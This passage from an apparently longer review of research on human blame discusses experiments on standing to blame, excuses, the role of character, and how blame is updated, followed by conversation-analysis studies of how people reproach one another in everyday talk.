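*Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, seems at first to contradict the poster. It found that people are willing to condemn a worse act more strongly but resist condemning a lesser act less strongly. In one experiment, 1,168 participants read about two real cases in random order. More than eighty women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of violent sexual assault, and five women had accused the comedian Louis CK of milder sexual misconduct. Participants chose a punishment for each man on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (the death penalty).

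Those who read about Louis CK first gave Weinstein 2.93 points more on average. Those who read about Weinstein first gave Louis CK only 2.09 points less, and 16.8% of them gave both men the same punishment, compared with 5.8% in the other order. The same pattern appeared with invented crimes that differed in only one respect, such as robbing one convenience store or several.

Geiser and colleagues think people fear seeming to make light of a serious wrong. Saying that one sexual offence is less bad than another may suggest that the speaker doesn't find such offences very bad. Their other experiments support this. The effect was larger for wrongs that seemed especially important to condemn, and observers' ratings of the moral character of people who scaled their condemnation up or down followed a similar pattern. So people seem to have a social reason to avoid underblaming.

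Both findings can be true. In the poster study people objected to intense criticism of mild offences, whereas Geiser and colleagues used sexual assault, armed robbery and stabbings. People may think badly of critics who overreact to a mild offence or underreact to a grave one. If so, they should worry more about being too lenient, and less about being too harsh, as offences become more serious. The two lines of research also differ because Geiser and colleagues asked mainly for punishments, which people may scale differently from words, and had participants consider two cases in a row. An experiment could test the explanation directly by crossing mild and grave offences with lenient and harsh critics and presenting one case at a time.

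### Who may criticise

Philosophers have long argued about whether "you're one to talk" has any force as a reply to criticism, since a hypocrite's criticism can be accurate and proportionate. Ghezae, Yang and Yu (2025), in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, tested whether ordinary people think it does. In five experiments, a total of 1,316 American participants read short stories in which one person blames another. They rated from 0 to 100 how legitimate and appropriate it was for the critic to blame the offender, whether he was the right person to do it and in a position to do it, and whether it was any of his business. The average of these ratings measured the critic's standing to blame.

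The first experiment had 213 participants. In its scenario, a chef called Ryan ignores a customer's request for very little salt, and his colleague Derek blames him for not caring about the customer. If Derek was a chef who had once made the same careless mistake, his standing was about 30 points lower than if he had once handled such a request carefully. This difference is more than one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

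In other versions Derek was the headwaiter, and he was either always rude to customers or worked hard to please them. He scored about 18 points lower when he was rude. He lost slightly more for a single lapse of the kind he was complaining about, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that it matters somewhat whether the critic broke the same rule as the offender or a different one, although the researchers conclude that it matters little so long as the wrongs are equally serious.

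The second experiment tested whether critics have to earn their standing. The 211 participants read about someone who hit his dog or someone who cheated on a partner. In the story about the dog, the critic either never hit his own dog, sometimes hit it, or didn't own one. The critic who sometimes hit his dog had 49 points less standing than the one who never did and 44 points less than the one without a dog. The critic without a dog was 6 points below the one who never hit his, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People apparently grant standing by default and withdraw it when a critic is shown to break the rule himself.

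A third experiment, with 201 participants, used a harder case. Mark steals from the supermarket where he works to support his poor family. He is blamed by his co-worker James, who is either equally poor and honest, equally poor and also a thief, or from a wealthy family. The rich James had 25 points more standing than the thief. He had only 5 points less than the honest poor James, again not a reliable difference, although one might expect people to object that a rich man has no idea what hunger is like.

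Ghezae and colleagues note that the gap between the untested critic and the rule-breaker shrank from 44 points to 25. They take this as evidence that experience matters more when the moral question is complicated, which puts James, who is rich and has none, at a disadvantage. But the gap between the rule-keeper and the rule-breaker also shrank, from 49 points to 31, even though both of those critics had the relevant experience. A simpler explanation is that people judge a man less harshly for stealing if he did it to feed his family.

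In the most revealing experiment, 363 participants read about someone criticizing a self-described vegan for eating meat. The critic was a vegan who kept to the diet, a vegan who also ate meat, or a meat-eater who had never claimed to be vegan. Some critics said that it is wrong for a vegan to eat meat, and others said that eating meat harms the environment.

When the complaint was about vegans, the ordinary meat-eater had 13 points more standing than the lapsed vegan. When it was about the environment, the two had equal standing, and the vegan who kept to the diet had much more than either. The ordinary meat-eater eats the same food in both cases, but the complaint determines whether doing so breaks the rule he is appealing to. Because his standing changed while his behaviour did not, it is hard to explain the results as mere dislike of people who behave badly.

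### Winning standing back

Almost everyone has broken most everyday rules at some time, so few people could criticise anyone if a past offence permanently disqualified them from doing so. In the fifth experiment, 328 participants read about Amanda, who blames her roommate Becky for downloading music illegally. In four versions, Amanda does it too, and the versions differ in whether she admits this to Becky and whether she privately feels guilty. In a fifth version, she has never done it.

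The innocent Amanda had the highest standing, about 54 points out of 100. When Amanda admitted her own downloads, her standing was about 7 points (0.43 standard deviations) higher if she felt guilty than if she didn't. When she kept quiet, guilt made no detectable difference. The test of whether guilt helps only when it comes with an admission fell short of significance (p = 0.064). In a further group of 53 people, Amanda told Becky that she felt guilty, and her standing was no higher than when she felt guilty privately.

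Participants also imagined being Becky and rated how willing they would be to accept the blame. They were about 14 points less willing if Amanda had admitted her own downloads than if she had said nothing about them, presumably because the admission gave Becky a reason to object to her. A critic who mainly wants to change someone's behaviour therefore has a motive to hide that she has done the same thing.

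In all these experiments, Americans with nothing at stake rated invented strangers. Ghezae and colleagues point out that some cultures tolerate attacks on the speaker more than others, so hypocrisy may hurt a critic more or less elsewhere.

### Norms about enforcing norms

Participants in these experiments also rated how blameworthy the offender was, and in none of the five did the rating differ significantly between versions of the story. They blamed Mark about as much for hitting his dog whether or not his critic hit dogs. So people can think an offender deserves blame and still think a particular person shouldn't be the one to blame him. The two judgments may not be completely independent, since three of the five tests came fairly close to significance, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08. But any effect on the offender's blame was far smaller than the effect on the critic's standing.

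People therefore hold norms about enforcing norms. Some rules cover what Tom may do with Ruth's message, and others cover whether Ruth may complain about it, how harshly, and on what grounds. People distinguish the two in ordinary replies. If Tom says, "You're right, but there's no need to shout," he concedes that he broke a rule about messages but complains that Ruth broke a rule about criticism.

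This makes it harder to infer people's norms from their criticism. If Ruth objects mildly, she may think the offence was minor, or she may think it was serious but be careful not to overblame. A colleague who has read out other people's messages himself may think Tom was wrong but say nothing because he knows what Tom would say back. A researcher who ignored the rules about criticism would underestimate how much both of them care about keeping messages private.

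People can also break the rules about criticism without realising it. In *Situational dependence and blames arrow*, the philosopher Isserow (2024) observes that a looming deadline, trouble at home or a heated phone call can partly excuse what someone does. Because people are bad at detecting such pressures on others, she argues, they fall short of the norms for how to blame, and do so fairly systematically. Frank might have had a phone call like that just before he hit Nora's car. Nora doesn't know about it, so she blames him as harshly as she would any careless driver. She might readily agree that the call mattered if he told her, but a researcher who saw only her first outburst could wrongly conclude that circumstances make no difference to her.

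## Experiments on what information changes blame

Nora might have blamed Frank less if she had known about his phone call. Psychologists test guesses like this by controlling what people learn about an offence. They can tell participants almost nothing and record which facts participants ask for. They can have participants rate blame before and after learning a new fact. Or they can give two groups the same story with one fact changed.

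### Which facts people ask for

Theories of blame disagree about whether Nora would want to know about the call. Steve Guglielmo, who helped develop the Path Model, compares their predictions in a 2015 review, *Moral judgment as information processing*. If blame depends on what the offender caused and what was in his mind, people who hear of something bad should try to find out both. According to Alicke's culpable control theory, a bad enough event makes people blame someone immediately, so they might rarely ask about that person's mind unless they had to justify their verdict.

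Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, ran three studies of what information people seek when judging blame. They predicted that people would follow the order of the Path Model, asking first about cause and intention and then about either reasons or prevention. One study restricted what participants could ask for, another let them ask open questions, and a third put them under time pressure. Participants were most likely to seek information in the predicted order, and were fastest when doing so, even under time pressure.

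The study with open questions is the most informative, because the experimenters didn't decide in advance which facts participants could consider. Its results also fit poorly with Alicke's account, since people who have already reached a verdict have little reason to ask whether the offender acted intentionally.

Still, people may ask for a fact without using it to decide how much to blame someone. Someone who has made up her mind about Frank may ask whether he did it on purpose because she hopes the answer is yes. The order of the questions also depends partly on how the concepts depend on one another. And the model is fairly flexible. An earlier version (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) allowed for default values, omitted steps and motivated reasoning. This is realistic, but a participant who never asks about intention then doesn't count against the model, because she may have assumed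 an answer.

### Whether the answers change their minds

Monroe and Malle's *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame* (2019) reports six experiments on whether people use facts about a violation's cause or the offender's mind when they assign blame. Students, internet users and members of the public judged how much blame someone deserved for a violation, learned a further fact of this kind, and judged again.

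Some of the new facts should have raised blame and others should have lowered it. In Frank's case, Nora might learn that he was reading a text message, or that he had swerved to miss a child. Monroe and Malle found that participants revised their judgements about as much in one direction as in the other, and more when the new fact was stronger. Their first judgement didn't seem to keep them from changing their minds. If Nora wanted to blame Frank, she would instead readily accept the news about the text message and resist the news about the child.

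The size of these revisions is harder to interpret, because the new fact always came last. In the first of two experiments in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, people gave more weight to whatever they read last. They punished an offender more if the story ended with his intention to do harm, and less if it ended with the news that nothing bad had happened. This order effect can't explain why the revisions were symmetrical, since mitigating and aggravating facts both came last. But it could make Nora lower her blame further on hearing about the phone call afterwards than if she had known about it all along.

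Monroe and Malle also found a limit to this symmetry in their last experiment, described in *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) of when people take an offender's mind into account. After learning that a violation was an accident or that the offender had a good reason for it, strong partisans in the United States lowered their blame less for a political opponent than for someone on their own side. In another study cited in the review, people attributed more intention and blame to political or racial outsiders than to insiders, despite having identical information about both. So people can follow the Path Model's questions and still be unfair, by requiring a better excuse from an opponent.

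Evidence on mental effort is mixed. Monroe and Malle found that people's revisions of blame stayed graded and symmetrical while they were doing another task. But Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in which a distracting task made people harsher about accidental harm. The distracted participants still recognised that the harm was accidental but gave that fact less weight. Perhaps updating experiments make an excuse easy to use because participants read it on its own.

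### Wrongness and blame respond to different facts

Monroe and Malle asked about blame, but Ruth might instead have told Tom that what he did was wrong. Cushman's experiments in *Crime and Punishment* (2008) suggest that this is a different kind of judgement, not a milder form of blame. In stories like the one about Jenny and her lab partner, he varied whether a person wanted to cause harm, whether she believed she would, and whether any harm occurred. Participants judged how wrong her act was, or how much blame or punishment she deserved.

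People's judgments of how wrong an act was depended mainly on what the person wanted and believed. If Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, people thought her act was about as wrong as if she had succeeded. Judgments of blame and punishment also depended on what she wanted and believed, but whether someone got hurt affected them much more than it affected judgments of wrongness. People thought that someone who caused harm by accident deserved some blame and punishment, even though they didn't think she had acted wrongly.

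The outcome changed blame but barely changed wrongness, which is evidence against treating the two as stronger and weaker measures of the same thing. Jenny's intentions changed wrongness ratings a great deal, so the outcome's small effect can't be explained by a general reluctance to change answers on that scale. Cushman concluded that people use two processes. One evaluates the agent's mind and largely determines how wrong they judge an act to be. The other starts from the harm and traces it back to whoever caused it. Judgments of blame and punishment draw on both.

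Some independent evidence supports this. Kupfer and colleagues report that children start to treat accidents as less naughty than deliberate harm at four or five, but keep basing punishment on the outcome until about seven. If a single process produced both judgements, we would expect them to change together. A later test, *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, also found that whether a person had caused the harm mattered more to blame than to wrongness. But the article questions Cushman's grouping of cause and outcome into one process, because outcome mattered less when the act was intentional, while cause mattered, if anything, slightly more. It therefore proposes three inputs to moral judgement instead of Cushman's two.

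The outcome affects blame even when the person did the same thing for the same reasons, which is puzzling. Nobes and co-authors (2023) tell a story about a man called Garmess with two endings, which differ only in who a second man, Drake, turns out to be. When Drake is an innocent family friend, people think Garmess deserves more blame and punishment. One explanation is that people treat the outcome as evidence. Drivers who hit someone are on average more careless than drivers who don't, so a collision is a reason to suspect that the driver wasn't looking. This fits easily into the Path Model, because carelessness bears on whether the driver could and should have prevented the harm.

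This can't be the whole explanation, though. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kneer and Machery, who measured how negligent people thought the agent was. People inferred more negligence from worse harm, but they also imposed stiffer penalties for worse harm when the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. The remaining effect is clearest for punishment, and it is harder to fit into a model in which blame for an accident depends on what the agent could have done to prevent it. Two equally careless drivers could have done equally much to prevent a death, but the one who killed somebody still gets the heavier sentence.

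If Cushman is right, how well a reply works should depend on which judgement the critic expresses. "It was an accident" should be a good answer to "That was wrong" but only a partial answer to "This is your fault." "Nobody got hurt" should work better against the complaint about fault than the one about wrongness. A researcher who coded both complaints as criticism would find that the same reply sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and might conclude that people apply their standards haphazardly.

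### Excuses that hide the rule

Suppose that Frank's speedometer sticks at 30 without his knowing and he drives at 40 where the limit is 30. He has an excellent excuse, but he has still broken the speed limit, which applies whatever a driver believes about his speed. The philosophers John Turri and Peter Blouw ran seven experiments on blameless rule-breaking, reported in *Excuse Validation* (2015), and roughly half the participants said that a person who had blamelessly broken a rule hadn't broken it. Turri and Blouw think people say this to avoid indirectly blaming someone they think doesn't deserve it, because "He broke the rule" sounds like an accusation.

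This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to work out a community's norms from its verdicts. A visitor who heard people say that Frank hadn't broken the speed limit might infer that the limit doesn't apply to drivers with faulty instruments. In fact, people think the limit does apply to these drivers, but excuse them if they couldn't have known their speed. If the limit applies to Frank, he should slow down as soon as someone tells him his true speed, and he may owe something to a pedestrian he hit before that. It is less clear why he would owe anything if he never broke a rule.

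Surveys have the same problem. If a researcher asked whether Frank had broken the limit and half the sample said no, she might report that people disagreed about the norm, even though they might all agree that nobody should drive at 40 there.

Excuse validation is also hard to fit with the Path Model. In the model, people first ask whether anything happened that broke a norm, and ask near the end whether the person could have foreseen it. If their answer about foresight can change their answer about the norm, they aren't simply following the path in order. Defenders of the model can reply that the excuse changes only what people say. On this view, people know that Frank was driving too fast, which is why he needs an excuse, but a yes-or-no question doesn't let them say "yes, but".

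Malle and colleagues give essentially this reply to Knobe's finding that most people say the head of a company harmed the environment intentionally. Knobe also tested a version in which the company's programme helps the environment, and the man again says he doesn't care about that effect. In this version, most people say he did *not* help it intentionally. His attitude to the side effect seems the same in both stories, so the difference in people's answers apparently comes from their moral opinion of what he did. That would reverse the order in the Path Model, in which people judge intention before blame.

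Malle and colleagues reply that people stop calling the harm intentional once they can say "knowingly" instead. This reply is good but limited. People choose a word that accuses the company head for much the same reason that they avoid one that would accuse Frank, and a wider choice of answers should help in both cases.

Another possible reply is that the man's attitude differs between the two stories. Someone who goes ahead despite a warning about harm shows that he is willing to cause it, while going ahead after hearing of a benefit shows little, because nobody needs to overcome anything to accept a benefit. On this view, people notice a real difference in his mind and blame him because of it. But later researchers found similar differences with other words, such as "knew" and "decided", and a reply about "intentionally" doesn't automatically cover those. People still disagree about whether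 blame changes what someone thinks about another person's mind or only how they describe it, though few doubt the difference between Knobe's two stories.

### Bad character

In Alicke's study, people gave a speeding driver more of the blame for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine. This is the best-known evidence that people don't process facts in an orderly way. Kupfer and colleagues add that participants attributed worse states of mind to him, such as recklessness. They also cite a study in which people judged that selfish individuals had acted more intentionally than unselfish ones who did the same thing. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) found that consequences had a larger effect on people's judgements when they had inferred that the person was bad.

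The cocaine also affected judgements about cause, which counts as a sign of a wish to blame under Malle and colleagues' test. But the psychologist Elizabeth Gilbert describes how this could happen without such a wish. If a person knows something relevant to a bad outcome, it is easy to imagine her acting differently and preventing it, so she seems more of a cause. In experiments by Gilbert and colleagues, which included a story about a woman called Julia and her malfunctioning lawnmower, relevant knowledge alone could affect how causal a person seemed. So an inference about someone's mind may also affect judgements about cause, and the test can't cleanly separate such inferences from a wish to blame.

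Another approach is to tell participants about the offender's mental state first and his character only afterwards. Murray, O'Neill and colleagues did this in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, which reports three preregistered studies with 662 people in total. In the first, 151 participants read that Jim had taken his roommate Bob's ice cream or spoiled a television programme for him, either by accident or on purpose and with a motive. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much Bob should blame him. Then they learned that Jim had a relevant vice or virtue, such as being dishonest or honest, and could adjust their blame by anything from −3 to +3.

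A vice raised participants' blame of Jim by 1.76 points on average, and a virtue lowered it by 0.52. These adjustments were about the same size whether Jim had acted by accident or on purpose, and changes in how intentional the act seemed didn't explain them. Participants would have had no reason to make them if character mattered only as a clue to what someone was thinking.

Vices had much more effect than virtues. This may be because people assume a roommate is honest until they hear otherwise, rather than because they want to blame. If so, learning that Jim is honest tells them little new.

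The next study, with 159 participants, comes close to a fair test of Alicke's theory because it included disliked traits that were unrelated to the offence. Some participants learned that the offender had a trait related to the wrong, such as selfishness, and others that he had an unrelated one, such as poor hygiene. People rated the two kinds of vice as equally undesirable (1.29 and 1.28 on a seven-point scale). Related traits moved blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction. Unrelated traits moved it by 0.14 points, which was not reliably different from zero, though the confidence interval ran up to 0.40, so a small effect is still possible. If simply disliking someone made people blame him more for whatever he did, participants should have blamed a thief with poor hygiene more than a clean one, but they hardly distinguished between the two.

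Murray and colleagues think character can affect blame in two ways. It can be a clue to what someone intended, as Malle and colleagues say, and it can make the wrong seem to reflect the kind of person they are. They tested this with 351 people, who read that Jim had deliberately taken the ice cream and then that he was typically honest or dishonest. Participants rated how far the theft reflected who Jim was "deep down inside", and these ratings partly accounted for the effect of his character on blame. This is the weakest of the three results. The researchers measured the ratings but did not manipulate them, so people who had decided to blame Jim more may have concluded that the theft showed who he was. The reported coefficients also have opposite signs, −0.22 for the effect through these ratings and 0.24 for the remaining effect of character. Taken literally, this would mean the two effects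 worked against each other. Murray and colleagues don't interpret them that way, so the minus sign may come from how they coded the conditions.

The Path Model may still be defensible, because Murray and colleagues checked whether Jim's dishonesty made the act seem more intentional, but not whether it made him seem more careless or his reasons seem worse. If an honest man takes your ice cream by accident, he probably thought it was his, whereas a dishonest man may not have checked the label. Murray and colleagues also discuss contrary evidence from a 2021 study by Sytsma, in which character predicted blame for an ambiguous event but stopped mattering once the story made the agent's motives and intentions clear. No one has yet fully reconciled the two results. Researchers agree that character affects how much people blame, but disagree about whether any of that effect remains after accounting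 for every reasonable inference people draw from character.

Murray and colleagues used only minor wrongs, because readers wouldn't believe that a kind man had deliberately killed his roommate's cat. They suspect that whether an act is typical of someone matters less for grave wrongs, since people don't make allowances for a murder just because it was out of character. For minor wrongs, their results help explain familiar remarks that the Path Model doesn't obviously account for. Ruth might say "You always do this," and Tom might say "You know I'm not normally like that." Tom would be admitting that he read out the message deliberately and without good reason, but still asking her to blame him less.

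### Where the offender's mind counts for less

Most of these participants, many of them in the United States, judged strangers in short stories. Kupfer and colleagues argue that people vary a good deal in how much they care about an offender's mind. Finding out what someone intended takes effort and can be socially risky, so on their account people do it when they benefit from getting it right, for example when deciding whether to keep working with the offender. Otherwise they rely more on what happened.

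People judge the same offence as less wrong when a friend or relative commits it than when a stranger does, and they often think it right for others to show such leniency. Kupfer and colleagues suspect that people also look harder for excuses for those they are close to, but acknowledge that few studies have tested this directly. A mother who forgives her son may have found a better explanation for his conduct, or she may have accepted the same explanation as everyone else and decided that it didn't matter.

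Culture may also affect blame. In some Pacific societies, people hold that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts, and ethnographers report that disputes there focus on actions and consequences. In a 2016 study of ten communities by Barrett and colleagues, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than people in the eight small-scale societies did. But answers varied between scenarios within every society, so people can't be divided simply by whether they care about intentions. Even where kinship largely fixes whom people deal with, they may care a lot about motives in particular cases. When Turkana cattle raiders accuse a man of desertion, they discuss whether he acted from cowardice before they punish him.

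Kupfer and others found that an offender's intention mattered as much for disgusting acts, such as breaking a taboo about food or sex, as for harmful ones when participants had equally good information about intention in both kinds of story. A later study found the same in Iran, where purity is an important moral concern. Researchers had previously thought that intention mattered less for disgusting acts, and early experiments supported this. Kupfer has a stake in this dispute, but the point about matching the information seems right. Kupfer and others also explain why the earlier view was appealing. People may feel disgusted by an act whether or not anyone intended it, just as they would be horrified to see someone stabbed by accident, but still judge the person leniently.

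The law offers clearer cases in which ignorance or good intentions don't help. Under strict liability, a court can convict someone or make him pay without proof that he intended or foresaw anything. In many places this applies to driving while drunk, selling alcohol to a minor and keeping dangerous animals. Many American and British jurisdictions used to excuse dog owners for a first bite, since they had no reason to think the dog was dangerous, but many have since removed that excuse. Kupfer and colleagues see a parallel with everyday judgement, where people also rely on outcomes when it is hard to establish what someone was thinking and the danger is great. The parallel is suggestive but loose, because lawmakers sometimes choose strict liability for being cheap to administer, and neither a driver who pays such a fine nor his neighbours need think he deserves any blame.

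Kupfer and colleagues' general theory is also hard to test as it stands, because it fits opposite results. People may condemn an offender without hearing his excuse because they want to look loyal, or examine the excuse carefully because they want to look fair. To test the theory, researchers would have to first measure what a person stood to gain from understanding the offender, then see whether that predicted how many questions she asked.

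### What a rating leaves out

Participants in these experiments believe what the experimenter tells them, such as that Jim took the ice cream by accident. Bob would have only Jim's word for it, and Jim has an obvious motive to lie. Experiments on updating therefore show how much an excuse reduces blame once people accept it, but reveal little about how often they accept it. In an actual quarrel, an excuse may fail because it is irrelevant or because nobody believes it, and these failures have very different implications for the norm.

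Participants also lose nothing by changing their minds. Nobody saw Monroe and Malle's participants make their first judgement, so nobody could accuse them of backing down. Nora has shouted at Frank in front of bystanders, so to change her mind she would have to admit that she had been unfair to him. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities demand evidence for criticism because it can harm the critic and the community as well as the offender. People who risk that harm might gather more evidence than participants do before they commit themselves, and might then be slower to give way.

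Ratings also depend on the other questions in the study. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports that people who rated wrongness first carried that answer over into their rating of punishment, while rating punishment first had no such effect on wrongness. The order of the questions could therefore partly hide the difference that Cushman found. The wording of a question also matters. Murray and colleagues asked how much Bob *should* blame Jim, which someone could answer by thinking about how guilty Jim was, or about what it would be sensible for Bob to do if he had to keep sharing a kitchen with him.

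## Recordings of people reproaching one another

In a real kitchen, Bob would have to decide whether to mention the ice cream, and Jim would have to answer him immediately. Researchers have to record people to find out what they do in such situations.

### What the next speaker's reply shows

Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded talk that would have happened even if no one were studying it. Analysts transcribe it in great detail, marking pauses to a tenth of a second, overlapping speech, changes in volume, and words that a speaker draws out or breaks off. Dersley (1998) explains in *Complaining and Arguing in Everyday Conversation* that even a pause can matter. People usually accept an invitation straight away, but before declining one they tend to hesitate, say "well", and give a reason they can't come. The host can often tell from half a second of silence that the answer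 will be no.

Analysts infer what a speaker was doing with a remark mainly from how the next speaker treats it, so they don't need to ask either person what they were thinking. In one of Dersley's recordings, two ice dancers are practising a move. Chris tells Jane to lift, she lifts her leg, and he says "No, no, no, no," without saying what is wrong or even that it is her fault. Jane answers that she can't lift and lean round there, so she evidently heard a complaint about her dancing. Chris replies that nobody told her to do that, so she seems to have guessed wrong about which fault he meant.

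Like any record of what people say, recordings miss the complaints people keep to themselves. The method is also slow because analysts have to wait for someone to break a rule, whereas Garfinkel's students broke rules on purpose.

### Four kinds of reproach

In *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, the sociologists Tanya Stivers, Andrew Chalfoun and Giovanni Rossi studied what people do when someone breaks a rule of conversation. They looked at turns that call for a particular kind of response, as a question calls for an answer, and collected cases in which the response broke the rules. They found 103 such cases in 44 interactions, 62 in American English and 41 in Italian. Speakers of the two languages handled them in much the same way.

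Some of these departures broke what the researchers call norms, such as the rule that a question needs a response. Others went against a "preference", which in this field means that some responses are favoured over others in conversation, such as accepting an offer over declining it. The term doesn't refer to what the speaker wants, so someone who turns down a drink because he isn't thirsty still departs from a preference.

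In this research, a reproach is an overt response that treats what someone did as a violation. An awkward silence or a laugh doesn't count. Sixty-two of the departures drew a reproach, and the researchers sorted the reproaches into four types, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Type | What the speaker does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Prompts the other person for the response that is still due | "Your turn" | 23 |
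| Request for confirmation | Checks whether the other person really means it | "You don't want a beverage?" | 4 |
| Challenge | Asks for an explanation, or contradicts the other person | "Why not?" | 16 |
| Sanction | Tells the other person that he has done something wrong | "Answer the damn question" | 19 |

"Your turn" comes from a family dinner. A mother had said that their toddler's hands needed washing, and the father had asked where the towel was but stayed in his chair. With this prompt, she treats him as someone about to get up, so he can still get up without admitting fault, which a sanction would not allow.

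Stivers and colleagues argue that the types form a scale, because people who switch from one type to another move up it. For example, when a man named Lance turned down a drink, one housemate asked, "You don't want a beverage?" Lance said, "No!", and a second housemate asked, "Why not?"

The line between the top two types is less clear. When a woman called Ada refused to say how things were going with her neighbours, her friend Bruna asked why she had to keep thinking of different questions. The researchers describe this as a challenge in one part of the article and as a sanction in another. The inconsistency matters because one of their two main claims is about how strong reproaches are.

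### The car radio

Their other main claim is that people reproach a departure mostly when the offender hasn't explained it. In their example, Brad is driving while his partner, Ally, works out aloud when they will arrive. He turns on the radio while she is still revising her estimate, and she keeps talking. He switches to the news, and she repeats her estimate over it. Then he turns the volume up so high that she is hard to hear on the recording. About half a second later she says "Hey", looking at the radio and then at him. He says he would like to hear the news to distract himself, but she cuts in with "So loud?" before he has finished.

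According to Stivers and colleagues, Ally held back while the noise might still have been an accident, and objected once it was clear that Brad would neither turn it down nor explain himself. They conclude that she faulted him mainly for not making his behaviour understandable.

This reading seems strained. Conversation analysts treat what Ally said next as the best evidence of what she objected to, and she complained about the volume. When Brad did offer an explanation, she talked over it. His last action was also the worst, because she could still make herself heard until then. The extract fits the simpler idea that people object when an offence gets bad enough.

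The counts are better evidence. In 34 cases the offender gave an account at the time of the departure, and others reproached 7 of these (21%). In the other 69 the offender gave none, and others reproached 55 (80%). The odds of a reproach were nearly 16 times as high without an account (95% confidence interval about 4 to 65). The rate was only about four times as high, but that is still a large difference.

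### Which reasons others accept

The accounts that others let pass were typically specific and cited something other than the speaker's own wishes. When Trish asked Nicki whether she had gone to an event the night before, Nicki said no, she was writing a paper, and Trish didn't object. The account that failed most often was some version of "I don't want to."

Furio's explanation failed because it was vague. He was baking Christmas cookies with his girlfriend Sofia when she asked him to help her family clean a large batch of sardines that afternoon. He declined, and after she thanked him sarcastically, he said he thought he had stuff to do. When she asked what, he said he didn't remember, but something. Sofia snorted and said this was just an excuse not to come.

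These failures are a problem for the claim that comprehensibility matters most. Sofia had no trouble understanding that the man didn't want to gut sardines, but she wanted a reason she could accept. Stivers and colleagues partly concede this when they say that the offender must not only make a violation intelligible but also distance himself from it by pointing to some outside constraint. This brings their finding much closer to the Path Model, because the reply's success then depends on how good the reason is. Nicki's paper is a better reason than Furio's "something", and it also lets Trish believe that Nicki had nothing against the event or the people at it.

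The researchers also report no apologies after these reproaches, only further accounts, which offenders gave in 18 of the 55 cases where they had given none at first. They take this as a sign that the violation itself wasn't the main issue. But the violations may just have been too small to call for an apology, as when someone didn't want a drink.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Stivers and colleagues gathered departures from their recordings as they came across them, rather than collecting every one, and then deliberately added more that contained a reproach. Their figures therefore can't show how often people reproach one another in ordinary life. Adding reproaches would not by itself distort the odds ratio, as long as the researchers were equally likely to pick up reproached cases with and without accounts.

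A bigger worry is that the researchers may have missed some departures. If somebody gives a curt "no" and the conversation moves on, there is neither an account nor a reproach for an analyst to notice. The collection contains 14 such cases. If the researchers overlooked another 40, the true reproach rate for unexplained departures would be about 50% instead of 80%. That would still be well above 21%, but the gap would be much smaller.

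The figures also don't show that accounts cause leniency. People are more likely to explain themselves when they have a good reason, and their friends may go easy on them because they can already guess the reason. Sometimes the reproach may affect whether the offender gives an account, because a quick reproach leaves no time to explain. Monroe and Malle's experiments on how people update blame make a causal effect plausible, but only for reasons that people believe.

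### Whether the offence matters

Stivers and colleagues tested whether the nature of the violation matters by comparing departures from norms, which they considered worse, with departures from preferences. Others reproached 15 of the 20 norm departures (75%) and 47 of the 83 preference departures (57%), a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.144). The reproaches were also similar in strength. Pursuits made up 47% of the reproaches for norm departures and 34% of those for preference departures, while sanctions made up 33% and 30% (p = 0.791).

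Twenty cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from about 3 points in the direction opposite to the one expected to about 40 points in the expected direction. The data are therefore compatible with severity making no difference or a very large one.

The range of offences was narrow too. The researchers excluded cases where the main wrong had nothing to do with the structure of conversation, such as breaches of table manners, family rules or university ethics. We can't learn whether people treat a lie differently from a theft by comparing an unanswered question with a declined drink. The researchers accept that some areas of life may have violations that no account could excuse.

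They claim that people save their harsher reproaches for offenders who persist, and support this mainly with extracts. In one, the talk-show host Stephen Colbert asks the news anchor Anderson Cooper what the hearings on the storming of the US Capitol will reveal. Cooper gives a bland answer, then an evasive one, then declines to answer, and Colbert tells him, "You're a newsman. Report." Colbert was entertaining a laughing audience, so he might have spoken to Cooper differently in private. The figures on pursuits and sanctions compare norms with preferences, and the main text gives no counts comparing persistent offenders with first-time ones.

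The best extract comes from an upholstery shop. Mike asks Joe what the difference is between a hassock and an ottoman, and Vic answers. Mike ignores him and asks Joe again. Vic answers again, talking over both of them, and Mike says, "Wait a minute, I didn't ask you." Stivers and colleagues say the two violations were essentially the same and only Vic's position had changed. But the first time, Vic could have thought the question was for anyone. The second time, he had heard Mike say Joe's name. In the Path Model, this is the difference between an honest mistake and an intentional violation. Persistence may matter so much because the offender loses his best excuse, that he made an honest mistake.

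None of this conflicts with the experimental finding that people disapprove of intense criticism of mild offences. Participants in the experiments judged what criticism would be appropriate, whereas the recordings show what people said about offences that were nearly all mild. Most of the reproaches were also weaker than a sanction, as one would expect if there is a norm against overblaming. The 19 sanctions may not be exceptions, since an observer who had heard Vic interrupt twice might think that he deserved one.

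There would be a real conflict if people reproached someone more harshly for persisting in a trivial offence than for committing a single serious one. Stivers and colleagues say that people do treat persistence in a minor violation as worse, but comparing norms with preferences doesn't test this. Researchers could test it by having one group of people rate how bad each offence was, without hearing the response, and another group rate how harsh each response was. They could then check whether persistence still predicted harshness among equally bad offences.

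### Answering back

Stivers and colleagues mostly recorded people who were getting on well. Dersley wanted recordings of arguments, which are hard to get because nobody knows when one will start. He took five arguments from television documentaries and obtained audio recordings of six others, some of which one party had made secretly. From these and some shorter clips, he collected about 100 sequences that began with a complaint to someone's face.

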